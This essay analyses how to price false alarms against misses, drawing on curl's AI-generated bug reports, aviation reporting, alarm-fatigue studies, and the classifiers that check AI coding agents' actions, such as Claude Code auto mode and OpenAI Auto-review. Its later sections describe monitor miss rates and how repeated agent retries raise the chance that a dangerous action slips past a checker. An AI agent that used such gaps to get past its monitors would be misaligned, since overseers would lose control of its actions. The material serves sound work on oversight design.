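By mid-2025, curl was receiving about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the year's reports were AI-written junk and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Even a report with a 2% chance of earning $500 is worth $10 on average to its sender, and a chatbot can write one in minutes.

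Curl's attempts to punish bad reporters mostly failed. According to LWN, banned users could open a new account the next day. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming worked to some degree. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, argues that rate limits and enforcement don't work unless the platform knows who is submitting.

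Without reliable identities, rules about a person's record can exclude everyone who has no record. Since February 2026, new researchers without a Signal score have been unable to report flaws to Node.js through HackerOne and have had to contact the security team on a chat service instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. The project also paused its bounties after losing outside funding, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, so a later change in its reports couldn't be attributed to the Signal rule alone. A developer controls which models raise flags, so it doesn't have this problem with identity.

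Curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026, which removed the reward for guessing without adding a penalty. In his *Daniel's week* summary of February 12, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports had gone down but that it was too early to draw conclusions, because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Curl soon moved back. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that, among other problems, GitHub had no labels for marking junk reports and no direct way to block the sender of a private report. A project needs records of junk reports to respond to a pattern of them.

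By April the confirmed share of reports had risen to 15–16%, about three times the mid-2025 figure. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were improving too. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that when he asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same trend, people from more than 25 said yes. Those projects had not all stopped paying bounties in February, so better tools probably explain much of the change. Across the whole of HackerOne, however, the share of submissions confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25% in the year to March 2026, while the number of submissions grew 76%.

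Better reports did not reduce the workload. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026, *The pressure*). The project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July (Feedbagel, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*). In October, it received about ten a day for several days (Stenberg 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24).

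Curl next required reporters, from October 26, to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He thinks reporters are unlikely to post a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate a problem. That is to be expected if bounties rise with severity and nobody loses points for exaggerating.

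In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and the fix it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

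The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, but 91% if ordinary bugs do too. The curl project had also recently begun to reject minor vulnerabilities that it would once have accepted. Penalizing every finding that isn't a vulnerability would discourage a model from reporting the 36 bugs, most of which curl wanted to fix. Scoring the finding and its severity separately would be better, because the model would then lose points only for calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability.

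HackerOne's points go too far in the other direction. If curl had closed the 36 bugs as informative and the last four findings as not applicable, the scanner's Signal would be $(5 \times 7 - 4 \times 5)/9$, or about 1.7, which is enough to qualify for Node.js because the 36 exaggerated reports don't count. The system can exclude someone who often invents flaws, but it does little to stop accurate reports of trivial flaws from piling up.

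AI has also greatly widened the gap between the cost of producing reports and the cost of reading them. A slide in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing each for 30 minutes would take $128,000 of engineers' time. A charge for each flag, like the one economists have proposed for bank reports, would make the sender bear some of that cost even when the findings are correct.

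Several companies have instead limited the number of reports. Apple capped open reports in August 2026 after unchecked AI findings filled its queue. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes concerns that the cap could delay credible reports. Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty program, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. A cap protects the reader's time without requiring anyone to decide which reports were false. But it also holds back a hacker who finds unusually many real flaws, which is partly why caps did worst in the economic model.

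### Unfounded notices to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people notify online platforms of content they consider illegal, such as a post that threatens someone. Under Article 23, after giving a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The same applies to people who misuse the platform's complaints system. According to the act's introduction, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could tell it was unfounded without any substantive analysis.

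One mistake is therefore not enough, and neither is a series of reasonable notices that the platform rejects. The platform has to consider the number of manifestly unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, if it can tell, what the person intended. Both the number and the share matter, because someone who sends 50 baseless notices among 1,000 makes more work for the platform than someone who sends five among six, but has a much better record.

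The act holds "trusted flaggers", expert organizations whose notices get priority, to a stricter standard. They can lose this status for submitting a significant number of notices that are inaccurate, imprecise or poorly supported, even if the flaws wouldn't be obvious to a layperson. Similarly, a developer could require greater accuracy from a monitor that can block commands than from one that only comments on them.

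Platforms must publish how many people they suspend for unfounded notices, but these counts can't show how many good notices the rule deterred. The total number of notices isn't much help either, because the same act required platforms to make notices easier to submit. Suspending someone also means the platform stops reading their correct notices along with the bad ones.

Penalizing only manifest errors should protect reasonable flags from graders' mistakes, but it would miss many of the bad reports curl receives. Stenberg describes AI reports as polished and technically correct but often wrong about security. Curl's maintainers recognized that the scanner's completely wrong finding was backwards, but this would not have been obvious to a layperson. A penalty limited to manifest errors might mainly teach a model to write convincing reports.

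### Aviation reports without blame

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake and reported it to their company, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting program. Pilots were wary of admitting errors to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports. Its analysts remove the names before sharing any information.

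The FAA can't use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the person can still avoid a fine or suspension by meeting these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
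- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The rules excuse a single honest error but not a repeated or deliberate one. "Repeated" refers to violations, so a pilot can send any number of reports, and no pilot is penalized for reporting something harmless.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and about 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Part of the growth came from online forms and from airlines' own safety programs, which pass reports to NASA. The reports have led to many safety alerts, but their effect on accidents is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. A pilot who expects the FAA to find out about a violation has an extra reason to report it.

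A 2001 law in Denmark required aviation staff to report safety incidents, made it an offense not to, protected those who reported from punishment and kept their names confidential. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers had probably kept quiet about nearly all such incidents before, since the number of incidents is unlikely to have risen 60-fold so quickly. But the law introduced the duty, the protection and the confidentiality together, so the increase doesn't show which mattered most.

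Aviation reporting is a better guide to how a model should report its own errors than to how it should flag other people's. The protection covers a mistake the pilot admits, while a penalty for false alarms depends on whether the report is correct. The equivalent for a model is to keep its admissions from lowering its score on the original task, as OpenAI does with confessions. The developer could still penalize errors it discovers independently, as the FAA can.

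Accepting every honest report also requires enough people to read them. NASA pays analysts to read each report and select some for full analysis. Curl's small team of maintainers struggled to keep up with ten reports a day, even though most described real problems.

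## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

In the earlier code-review example, a false alarm takes an engineer ten minutes to check and a missed bug adds five hours of work. Ten minutes alone would justify only a small penalty. The case for a larger one rests mostly on the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have received many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Researchers have looked for this effect in laboratories, hospitals and places that receive tornado warnings, but haven't always found it.

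### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish two ways of trusting a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the owner has reason to comply less but can still rely on its silence, since it would presumably go off in a fire too. If the detector once stayed silent during a fire, the owner should rely on it less but still run when it sounds. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

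Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting while also watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 main trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. Students in the other three groups had a system that gave spoken alerts, and they knew whether theirs was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The two faulty systems each made 32 errors.

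| Warning system | Average time to respond to a failure | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The students whose system raised false alarms did worse than those with no system, even though the false-alarm system never missed a failure and 40 of its 72 alerts were right. Their slow responses suggest they checked the gauge after each alert. Even so, they went along with about a third of the false alarms. Students whose system missed failures responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect system.

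False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory doesn't predict. A system that never misses is always right when it is silent, so these students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Yet they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect system, even before any alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

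This result is weaker evidence for penalizing false alarms than it first appears. Each group had only seven or eight students in the final analysis, and the difference in ball control between the two faulty systems was not statistically significant. More importantly, the students could see the gauge, so they could catch failures the system missed. Someone who uses a monitor to watch an AI agent may have no comparable way to catch what it misses. A miss can then let the agent delete a database, and the experiment did not compare harms of that kind.

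### When people can check an alarm

False alarms would be especially damaging if people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as are right, a pattern called *probability matching*. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier laboratory studies in which people did this after learning that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. If people respond to a quarter of a monitor's alarms and can't tell which are real, they will act on only a quarter of the real problems it flags. The share of all problems that somebody acts on is then the monitor's recall multiplied by its precision.

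On that assumption, o4-mini is the better of the two *StepShield* monitors, even though it misses more rogue runs. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, GPT-4.1-mini has a recall of 95% and a precision of 60%, so people would act on about 57% of the rogue runs. o4-mini has a recall of 88% and a precision of 89%, so they would act on over 78%. Reducing false alarms would be worthwhile here even if checking them took no time.

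People do better than this when they can examine the evidence behind an alarm. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, 52 volunteers played junior security analysts. They were recruited through a university's computer security courses, its security office and computing mailing lists. Each alarm reported that somebody had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, within an implausibly short time. The volunteers could see details such as the type of internet provider and the chance that the user had disguised their location, and they had a guide to interpreting these details. They decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

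Each volunteer judged 50 alarms. In one group, half of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The volunteers didn't know how reliable the alarms were, and they never learned whether their decisions were right. The table gives medians, excluding one volunteer whose data the researchers discarded.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
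| Share of escalations that were right | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 74% | 76% |
| Time to judge all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The paper's summary describes these results as 47% lower precision and 40% more time. The precision figure is a drop of 47 percentage points, and it doesn't show that false alarms made anyone's judgment worse. The groups' average scores imply that volunteers escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and about 23% in the second. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with its own error rates, its precision would have been about 31%. The drop comes from the base rate, just as a monitor's precision falls when real problems are rare.

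The extra time is harder to dismiss, but it may only mean that false alarms take longer to judge than real ones. If a false alarm took about 25 seconds and a real one about 7, the second group would have needed about 40% longer without anyone becoming slower. The researchers write that they still need to compare the two kinds of alarm. They also found no significant difference in the share of attacks that people caught, though an experiment on fraudulent emails had found a decline when 99% of the messages were harmless. The hour-long session may have been too short to wear people down, and wrong decisions had no consequences.

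### Hospital monitors

Nurses work with false alarms for years. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors, which track heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Specially trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

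Many of the correct alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Of 168 alarms that correctly identified one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Other alarms kept reporting a long-standing condition staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding an alarm only when that condition starts or stops. Penalizing only incorrect alarms would not reduce either kind of interruption.

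*Alarm fatigue* is the medical name for the cry-wolf effect. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 patient deaths related to alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, attributed most of them to alarm fatigue. In a 2010 case that Drew and colleagues describe, a monitor repeatedly signaled a low heart rate before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing the alarms. Such cases show that people can fail to respond to real alarms, but not how much faster the staff would have responded after fewer false ones.

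For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers at a children's hospital filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients and timed how long a nurse took to check on a child when an alarm sounded with no staff in the room. They called an alarm *actionable* if it led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms correctly described the child's condition but only 13% were actionable, and on an ordinary ward 1% were.

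| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to the recordings. In the raw figures for the ward, the median response was quickest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, but a quarter of those alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. The study was too small to account for the nurses' workload or how ill each child was. A nurse with several demanding patients might respond slowly because she is busy, and those patients would also set off more alarms.

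A larger study of the same question, led by Christopher Bonafide at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, found no such effect. It followed 38 nurses and 100 patients, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. After the researchers accounted for other factors, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded.

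Other factors made a large difference to how quickly nurses responded. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same child had needed treatment, and 10.7 minutes if none had. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be an emergency.

The later study is the better test of whether a recent burst of false alarms slows nurses down, and it suggests that workload or illness explained much of the earlier result. But it can't rule out fatigue that builds up more slowly. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes and their more experienced colleagues in 8.8. Perhaps the experienced nurses had learned over the years that most alarms could wait, and would learn nothing new from another 50 in one afternoon. They may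 also have been better at spotting the alarms that mattered, or have had other duties.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms by the National Weather Service's definition. Forecasters call the share of warnings not followed by a tornado the *false-alarm ratio*, which equals one minus precision.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other influences such as tornado strength. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

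They also compared the harm from false alarms with the benefit of warning people earlier. The two effects were about equal, which suggested that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning more or less readily. If that is right, false alarms lead to deaths, but so would a penalty large enough to make forecasters hold back warnings. The finding is indirect, however, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

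For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter, looked for more information or protected their property. The odds of doing any of these were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point in the ratio.

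The same people had little idea how common false alarms were. In most counties, more than half of warnings were false alarms, but 65% of respondents rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. Their ratings didn't track the actual rate in their county or predict how they responded to warnings. People may have learned to discount warnings without being able to say why, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result, and note that most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

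*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect for tornado warnings either. The study surveyed about 4,160 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties were false alarms. Neither this percentage nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Respondents estimated the percentage at 39% on average, and those who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to have acted.

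Too few respondents alone doesn't explain the difference between the two surveys. Judging by the published significance levels, Lim and colleagues had enough data to detect an effect as steep as the one Trainor and colleagues reported. The surveys covered different regions, and Lim's respondents may have been recalling much older warnings. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

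Tornado warnings are also much rarer than hospital alarms. Lim's respondents lived in counties that averaged 12.6 warnings in five years, so they received perhaps two false ones a year. Taking shelter is also a small inconvenience compared with being killed by a tornado. When a warning proved false, people reported more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. Fifty-eight percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

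The reason for a false alarm may also matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, many distinguished warnings that were justified at the time from warnings that never had a basis. This resembles the difference between a reasonable flag and a meritless one. University College London's Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms because this can reduce skepticism. A model could similarly show the evidence behind each flag, so that a reader who finds no problem can still see why the model raised the flag.

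Misses damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. A developer who penalizes false alarms to protect users' trust could therefore lose some of that trust through additional misses.

### Permission prompts

The closest evidence on AI comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. A research vendor then hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

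Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would make the later group more careless from the start.

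The setting may also have made all the testers less careful. They were paid to finish a session and worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. A developer guarding a company's production database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though it's hard to say how many more. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

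A permission prompt doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the command, so most of the prompts weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Most of the commands were probably routine. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The testers' failure to notice an obviously dangerous command is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

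The testers' behavior shows what can happen when a system refers nearly everything to a person. In the earlier example with a review penalty of 1, it was worth asking a perfect reviewer about any case where the probability of a real problem was between 0.1 and 0.9. If the reviewer finds fewer than 20% of the real problems, asking is never the best choice. The testers found fewer than 20% even early in their sessions.

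Anthropic found that 62% of real users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, people who click through routine prompts evidently read some of what an agent asks them.

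### The cost of one more false alarm

The penalty formula leaves out how many flags the recipient already has. Suppose an engineer has time to check 20 of a code reviewer's comments a day, at ten minutes each. Two of the day's comments identify real bugs, and each bug caught saves five hours. If more than 20 comments arrive, the engineer checks 20 at random.

| Comments that day | Real bugs found, on average | Cost of one more false alarm |
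|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 29 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1 minute |

Up to the twentieth comment, a false alarm takes ten minutes of the engineer's time and does no other harm. A false alarm in the twenty-first comment competes with the other 20 comments for attention, and if the engineer misses one of the two real bugs because of it, the team loses five hours. The average loss from that false alarm is 29 minutes. By the hundredth comment, the engineer is already missing most of the bugs, so one more false alarm makes little difference.

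A fixed penalty of ten minutes for a false alarm is too small once 20 comments fill the engineer's day. Each of the first 20 is worth making if it has at least a 3.3% chance of identifying a bug. The twenty-first should have at least a 10% chance, because checking it would take time from the others, which average 10%. The right penalty could be higher still if false alarms make the engineer lose trust and check fewer than 20 comments.

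When an engineer gets 100 comments a day, removing five false alarms would make almost no difference, and a developer who tried it might conclude that false alarms don't matter. But removing 80 would let the engineer find both bugs instead of 0.4 on average, which saves eight hours. The Philadelphia nurses may have been in a similar position. If only one alarm in 235 needs action, a few dozen more or fewer could hardly change how a nurse treats the next one. By contrast, people who get two false tornado warnings a year may have attention to spare. This would explain why some studies find no cry-wolf effect, but a simpler explanation is that the effect is weak.

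Training is a poor place to account for these differences. A grader usually scores one piece of code at a time, and neither the grader nor the model has information on how many comments the engineer will receive that day, including those from other tools. The software that delivers the comments can count them. If the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, the software can also raise the threshold for showing a comment as the count grows, or put the most probable and most serious problems first.

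Software that delivers alerts can also wait before interrupting anyone. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of these interruptions, although some alarms may have been short only because a nurse responded. An AI monitor could delay a minor alert about an agent's plan until the agent's next step confirms the problem or rules it out, but it couldn't safely delay an alert about a command that deletes data.

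The most serious flags need separate treatment. Nurses in Philadelphia reached a child within 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a life-threatening rhythm, despite thousands of other alarms. A category of urgent flags can also keep people's attention if it stays small and fairly accurate. A false alarm in that category does more harm than one among routine comments, because it weakens the response to the flags that matter most. Missing an urgent problem is worse still, so the developer should raise the penalties for both false alarms and misses in that category and keep the threshold for flagging low. The model should also lose points for marking a routine problem as urgent, even if the problem is real.

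## How deployed code reviewers and action checkers price false alarms

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they balance false alarms against misses in the models that check their coding agents' work. A code reviewer's false alarm takes up an engineer's time. False alarms can do much less harm when a checker stops a command, because they mostly interrupt another model, which can try something else.

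### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI wants its code reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the probability $p$ that a comment is correct, the cost $S$ that a correct comment saves, the effort $V$ of checking it, and the further damage $F$ if it is wrong. They want comments that maximize

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

The engineer has to check every comment, so $V$ applies whether or not it is correct. Commenting beats silence when this value is above zero, or

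$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

This is the general threshold formula with a reward of $S-V$ for a correct flag and a penalty of $V+F$ for a false alarm. A miss needs no separate penalty because $S$ already includes the harm that a correct comment prevents. The figures below are illustrative.

| Saved if correct ($S$) | Checking ($V$) | Damage if wrong ($F$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
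| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

With savings of 100, a checking cost of 10 and a false-alarm cost of 20, the reviewer should comment when it is more than 25% sure. Without the false-alarm cost, the threshold would be 10%. In the last row, even a comment that is certain to be correct only breaks even. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out. A penalty for false alarms alone would not discourage the reviewer from pointing it out, because the typo is real.

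OpenAI hasn't published values for these costs, and Trębacz and colleagues call their balance an "opinionated guess." They gave up some recall so that engineers would not bypass the tool. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of bugs but half the teams switch it off, while a second finds 60% and nine teams in ten keep it. The second catches more bugs overall, 54% against 40%. The post doesn't measure how many engineers would have stopped using a noisier reviewer, so we don't know whether OpenAI faced numbers like these.

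When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code reduced false alarms, as stricter settings did, and also helped it find more important bugs. Teams can also adjust the balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms through written guidelines, which can ask for only critical bugs, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

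Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a later version of the reviewer that reads a project's own rules. In OpenAI's main test, it found 98% of the rule violations it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% for the control. The tests also checked whether it would leave clean changes and valid exceptions alone, but Srikanth gives no figure for that. He says broad rules easily created noise and recommends narrowing or deleting any rule that keeps doing so.

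Uber controls false alarms by filtering comments after its code reviewer writes them. According to *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), a second model gives each comment a confidence score, and Uber discards those below a threshold that varies with the programming language and the type of comment. Uber also suppresses whole categories that engineers have rated poorly, such as remarks on readability. This filtering is easy to adjust, but engineers may rate a category poorly because its comments are wrong or because they find them tedious, and the filter treats both cases the same way.

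A mistaken comment does more harm when it can stop the work. OpenAI now runs an automatic security check on every code change and blocks any change it flags, according to *Codex主管Tibo*, Long Yue's Chinese-language account of an interview with the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the block raises $F$ from 20 to 100, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 55%. But a security flaw can also do far more damage than an ordinary bug. If $S$ rises to 1,000 with $F$ still at 100, the threshold falls to 10%.

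### Checks that nobody reads

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code when training models to write it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks can be over-sensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more during training than avoiding false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

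The argument is right about engineers' time, but a false alarm in training still does damage because it lowers the reward for correct code. If the errors are random, they mostly slow training down. If the check consistently flags something harmless, such as code without redundant safeguards, the model learns to add them everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a check may produce overly cautious or stylized code, and they train the reviewer for engineers as a separate task.

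### A fast filter and a slower second look

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

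| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only remove blocks. It removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of its correct blocks on the real dangerous actions. The sample has only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at spotting those too.

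In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had the fewest misses when the user's messages were hidden from it, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Whether the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one checked action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions, the reasoning stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is roughly 780 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. The share of blocked actions that are dangerous rises from about 1% to 17%.

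### What a retry saves

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says that a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another route. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a task with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, so if every block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail because of one.

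Quick retries also weaken the case for the reasoning stage. If each false alarm leaves the agent idle for half an hour until the user returns, 780 of them waste 390 hours, compared with 6.5 hours if the agent recovers in 30 seconds. With 30-second recovery, and assuming that one action in a thousand is dangerous, the fast filter alone would be the better checker whenever a miss destroys more than a day's work.

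But if the filter alone decided what to block, false alarms would soon use up the allowed retries. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, a task with 200 checked actions would have 17 false alarms on average and about a one-in-four chance of reaching 20. When no user is available, a false alarm that reaches either limit ends the whole run.

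Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent makes three independent attempts at the same harm, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%. The real figure may be lower because repeated attempts are probably not independent, but the added risk is a reason to stop an agent that keeps trying.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

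Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's equivalent, released in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. The post illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

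| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted somebody. With Auto-review only three did.

The last two rows greatly affect the estimate of how much time a false alarm wastes. If a retry takes 30 seconds and waiting for the user takes half an hour, the seven denials add 92 minutes, 90 of them from the three that reached the user. The average delay is then about 13 minutes rather than 30 seconds. At that average, the 780 false alarms in the earlier example would waste about 170 hours, and the reasoning stage looks worthwhile again. Some of the three denials may have been correct, in which case stopping to ask was right. Still, developers should measure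 how often the agent fails to recover before assuming that false alarms waste little time.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex may not use a workaround to get the same result after a denial. It can continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise has to ask the user. Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A rolling limit suits long tasks better than a fixed total, because a low, steady rate of false alarms never reaches it. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

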